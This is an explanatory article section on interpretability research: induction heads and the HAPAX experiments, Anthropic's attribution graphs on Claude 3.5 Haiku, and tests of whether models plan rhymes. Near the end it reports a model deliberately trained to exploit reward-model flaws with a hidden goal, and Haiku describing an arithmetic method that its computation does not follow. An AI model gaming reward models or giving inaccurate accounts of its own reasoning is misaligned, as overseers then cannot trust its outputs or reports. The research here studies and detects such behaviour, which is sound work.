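| 34 abstractive tasks, average | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| The same, with the right answer never among the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |
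| Naming a country's capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 29.1 |
| Picking the first of five items | 95.6 | 17.1 | 27.0 |

HAPAX severely reduced performance on extractive tasks but barely changed average performance on abstractive ones. When the right answer was never among the examples, the two models also began to learn the abstractive tasks at similar points in training. Function-vector heads still developed under HAPAX, and removing them hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high prefix-matching scores did. This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require a sudden, strong rise in induction heads.

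HAPAX's 7-point lead in the second row doesn't show that suppressing induction *improves* few-shot learning, because HAPAX does more than remove the reward for copying. When a token has appeared before, training counts only continuations that did not follow it earlier, so the model gains by ruling out whatever came next last time. Of its ten strongest prefix-matching heads, six lowered the score of the token that induction would copy, compared with two in the ordinary model. When none of the earlier answers can be right, a model that tends to avoid them has an advantage over one that tends to copy them.

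Some induction also remained. The stricter version suppressed more of it, but average accuracy on abstractive tasks fell by almost half. Şahin and colleagues attribute such losses to removing useful training signal along with the copying, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a real need for induction. Most of the results come from one run per condition, although two further runs and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

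In the ordinary model, removing just the two strongest previous token heads brought accuracy close to zero, while under HAPAX accuracy fell more gradually. Induction and other kinds of in-context learning may both use information about previous tokens. If so, the arrival of that information would be a shared cause that makes them develop together.

### Which claim survives on which measure

Şahin and colleagues also split the token-loss difference by whether induction could predict the 50th and 500th tokens. Over all text, the ordinary model showed the sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues had reported in 2022, while the HAPAX models got worse during training. That decline was expected, because nothing rewarded the HAPAX models for predicting repeated text. On samples where induction could predict neither token, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise and did not differ significantly from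 the HAPAX models. The rise reported in 2022 was therefore mostly an improvement in copying.

This supports the original claim on its original measure, at least for the moment when induction heads form. In small attention-only models, ablation shows that these heads remain the main source of the token-loss difference throughout training. In larger models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affect the difference more than function-vector heads do, but the gap shrinks with model size. That comparison also doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the difference. In the smallest models Yin and Steinhardt tested, ablating induction heads affected it no more than ablating random heads, which fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models.

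The role of induction heads in few-shot learning depends on the task. The HAPAX results suggest that extracting an answer from the prompt relies heavily on the ability to copy. In models above about 1 billion parameters, induction heads are not the main mechanism for tasks where the model must supply the answer itself.

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the difference between their conclusion and the 2022 conclusion mainly to the change in measure. That change can't explain their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy and found that it fell after they removed induction heads. The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads is a more likely explanation.

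The broadest version of the hypothesis, which includes heads that match similar patterns instead of identical ones, is harder to test because researchers find induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, where the repeated patterns are all identical. A head that matched patterns only by meaning would get a low score, so ablating the highest-scoring heads would not remove it.

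## Evidence from large production models

Researchers found the IOI circuit by choosing a narrow task and testing heads in a small model with public weights. Developers of commercial models often want to know how a much larger network arrived at one particular answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for this in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one output token on one prompt. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

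### From a substitute model to a graph

The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to do an MLP's job. It predicts what the MLP will output from what the MLP reads, with only a few features active at a time. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If a_k is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output of the MLP at layer n is

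ŷ_n = W_(1→n) a_1 + W_(2→n) a_2 + … + W_(n→n) a_n

The transcoder learns the weights in each W. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations.
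2. Build a substitute for this prompt. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, the attention patterns and normalisation factors stay as they were in the real run, and fixed error terms make up for whatever the transcoder got wrong.
3. Calculate an edge from each active feature to each later one it feeds, by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight that links the two.
4. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
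5. Group features with similar roles by hand, such as several features that respond to Texas.
6. Suppress or activate a group in the original model, and compare the effects with those the graph predicts.

The graph for this prompt had one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

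### Which steps test the original model

Steps 2 to 5 all describe the substitute. Its output on the prompt is exactly the same as Haiku's because the error terms force the match, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Suppose the original computes x² and the substitute computes 2x plus a fixed correction. At x = 3, a correction of 3 makes both equal 9. At x = 4, the original gives 16 and the substitute gives 11. Similarly, the substitute can agree with Haiku on a prompt and still respond differently to a change.

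Only step 6 changes the original model, and some of its results are also nearly automatic. Researchers use the transcoder's weights to calculate a feature's activation from Haiku's residual stream, so the feature isn't itself a part of Haiku. If feature A writes along a direction that feature B reads, subtracting A's contribution lowers B by simple arithmetic, provided the attention patterns stay fixed, as they did in the validation experiments. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the later effects as the real test. If the graph has a path from A through B and C to a word, the test is whether suppressing A also weakens C and the word. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't depend on activations calculated with the transcoder.

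The two papers give several figures for how well all this works:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts for which the graph gave satisfying insight (Haiku) | About a quarter |
| Same most likely next token when the transcoder replaces the MLPs without error terms (18-layer research model) | 50% |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it (20 prompts) | 0.72 |
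| Similarity between the substitute's and the original's response to a change, one layer later (cosine) | About 0.8 |

The first figure is an informal estimate. The second comes from prompts that the research model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest words. The correlation compares only the sizes of effects, so it doesn't show whether the graph predicts their direction. The similarity also falls as the change passes through more layers, and errors in the size of the change grow even faster. Long paths are therefore less reliable than short ones, although they are often the most interesting part of a graph.

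The case studies used less strict standards than these measurements, although Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, looked for effects in the right direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their ordinary values, or well above those values. Such settings may activate routes that natural inputs never activate, a problem that Grant and colleagues demonstrated.

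Copying the attention patterns from the real run also hides some mechanisms completely. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show why a head attended there, so it leaves out the mechanism that defines an induction head. The cross-layer transcoder can also make a computation look shorter in the graph, because one feature can write to many layers. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer, gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version had only features from the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it would be wrong if Haiku used the longer chain. Weight-sparse transformers avoid this risk by making the model itself readable, though nobody has trained a competitive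 commercial model that way.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A language model outputs one token at a time, so it could write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the last word and then choosing one that rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

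The graph for "rabbit" linked the word to features at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" contributed to features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn contributed to the final word. When the researchers suppressed or injected candidate words and rhyming sounds at the line break, the probability of the last word changed strongly. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the end of the line to suit "habit".

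To test whether position mattered, the researchers suppressed both candidate words and injected a feature for "green" at one token position at a time. Only the intervention at the line break had an effect. This suggests that later processing takes the planned word from the line break, because a feature that simply made "green" more likely as the next word should have worked best just before the end of the line.

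They also injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line ending in "light", for example, it wrote a line ending in "verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. One published example ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

Injecting a word shows that the model can write towards it, but not that the model chooses a word in advance without intervention. The carrot couplet is better evidence of such planning because the suppressed features were active in an ordinary run. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the transcoder had no feature for the word or the model was not planning.

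### Effects on the word and on the text before it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the rhyming result into a stricter definition. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that word or concept later.
- Backward planning: it also causes the model to write text that prepares for it.

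Predicting a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show planning, because this would also work on a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and plans nothing. Finding an early representation that causes the future word is not enough either. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might already be present at "Texas" and cause the answer, but the model's choice of "is" might not depend on which city comes next.

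In the simplest test, a model must choose "a" or "an" to fit the word it will say next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to say "accountant" should first say "an". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

Attribution graphs contained features for words such as "accountant" before the article, even in some models that usually failed. Setting these features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five greatly increased the probability of "an". Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed randomly selected features active at the same position.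 Removing these sometimes made the models worse, but boosting them didn't help.

A planned word such as "accountant" influences the choice of article mostly through other features, including ones that promote the right article. To test whether the direction for "accountant" raises the score of "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planned word while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and the boost hurt as often as it helped.

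Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Given 985 opening lines, the larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance. But Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning, even in these models, so by their definition the models were not planning the line as Haiku seemed to. A different general approach is unlikely to explain the contrast, because Ameisen worked on both studies and the methods were similar. Haiku may be better at planning, or the transcoders for Qwen may have missed the relevant features.

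*What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar two-part definition and reports more positive results from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It steered the models by adding the difference between two average activations, which changed both the later word and the text leading to it. These results conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than they appear to, because Hanna and Ameisen also saw both effects when they steered Qwen towards planned words in prose, and both effects grew with model size. Steering shows that a model can use a plan that an experimenter supplies, while their couplet experiment looked for plans the model had formed itself.

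Results also vary by position and model family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and compared accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first word of the new line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the line break's advantage rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest model showed a clear advantage. This fits the idea that larger models store a plan at the line break, but the probes don't show that the models use it. Because the two lines rhyme, a probe might partly rely on the sound of the line that has just ended. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ma and Rui (2026) intervened on future rhymes and found effects that varied by model and position.

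Jung and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and control in longer texts. They trained probes to predict what kind of event would come next in a story, and the probes worked best on a Gemma model. Yet steering along the probe's direction for social events did not control Gemma's stories in a pilot with 30 stories per condition. In OLMo, an open model whose events were harder to decode, strong steering raised or lowered the share of social events as intended. The researchers compared this with steering along a random direction of the same length. They measured changes in the events themselves, not in the text that prepared for them, so the experiment does not test backward planning.

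### Interventions behind safety claims

Developers hope to use the same tools to check whether a model's stated reasons match its computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph instead had one path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit, much like the narrow rules Nikankin and colleagues had found in other models.

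Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path, left the other path mostly intact, and changed the answer from 95 to 98. Suppressing the features for rough size had the opposite effect. This contrast is a useful control, because general damage to the model would have disrupted both paths. The exact answers are harder to explain. The answer 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had been added to itself, but suppressing the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The experiment is good evidence for two partly separate paths and against taking the model's explanation literally, but it doesn't establish every step of the graph.

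A second case concerns made-up answers. Haiku's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Changing these features could make the model answer without the necessary information, or decline when it had it. Lindsey and colleagues traced one real error to this mechanism. When asked for a paper by a particular author, the model recognised the name and gave a false answer instead of declining. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it would omit those that a familiar name had switched off. To find the mechanism, the researchers had to compare a familiar name, Michael Jordan, with an unfamiliar one, Michael Batkin.

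The most direct safety test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, features for the reward models' flaws contributed only weakly to this answer, and other recipe features contributed more. But suppressing the flaw features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak contribution can decide between two close candidates, or the graph may have underestimated it. Suppressing unrelated features equally strongly would help show whether the answer was just easy to change. The researchers also already knew about the hidden goal, so the case doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown one.

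Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method would probably miss important problems, and that finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model refused a scrambled-text request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

Outsiders can repeat the method but not these experiments, because interventions on Haiku require access to its weights. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as a biased sample of successes, and nobody outside Anthropic can draw a fresh sample from the same model. For the open-weight model Gemma 2, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the version with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for the one with 9 billion. The AI company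 Goodfire tested the approach on a simple behaviour in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have published further replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform. These replications and extensions can show whether attribution graphs work in general, but they can't confirm what happens inside Haiku.
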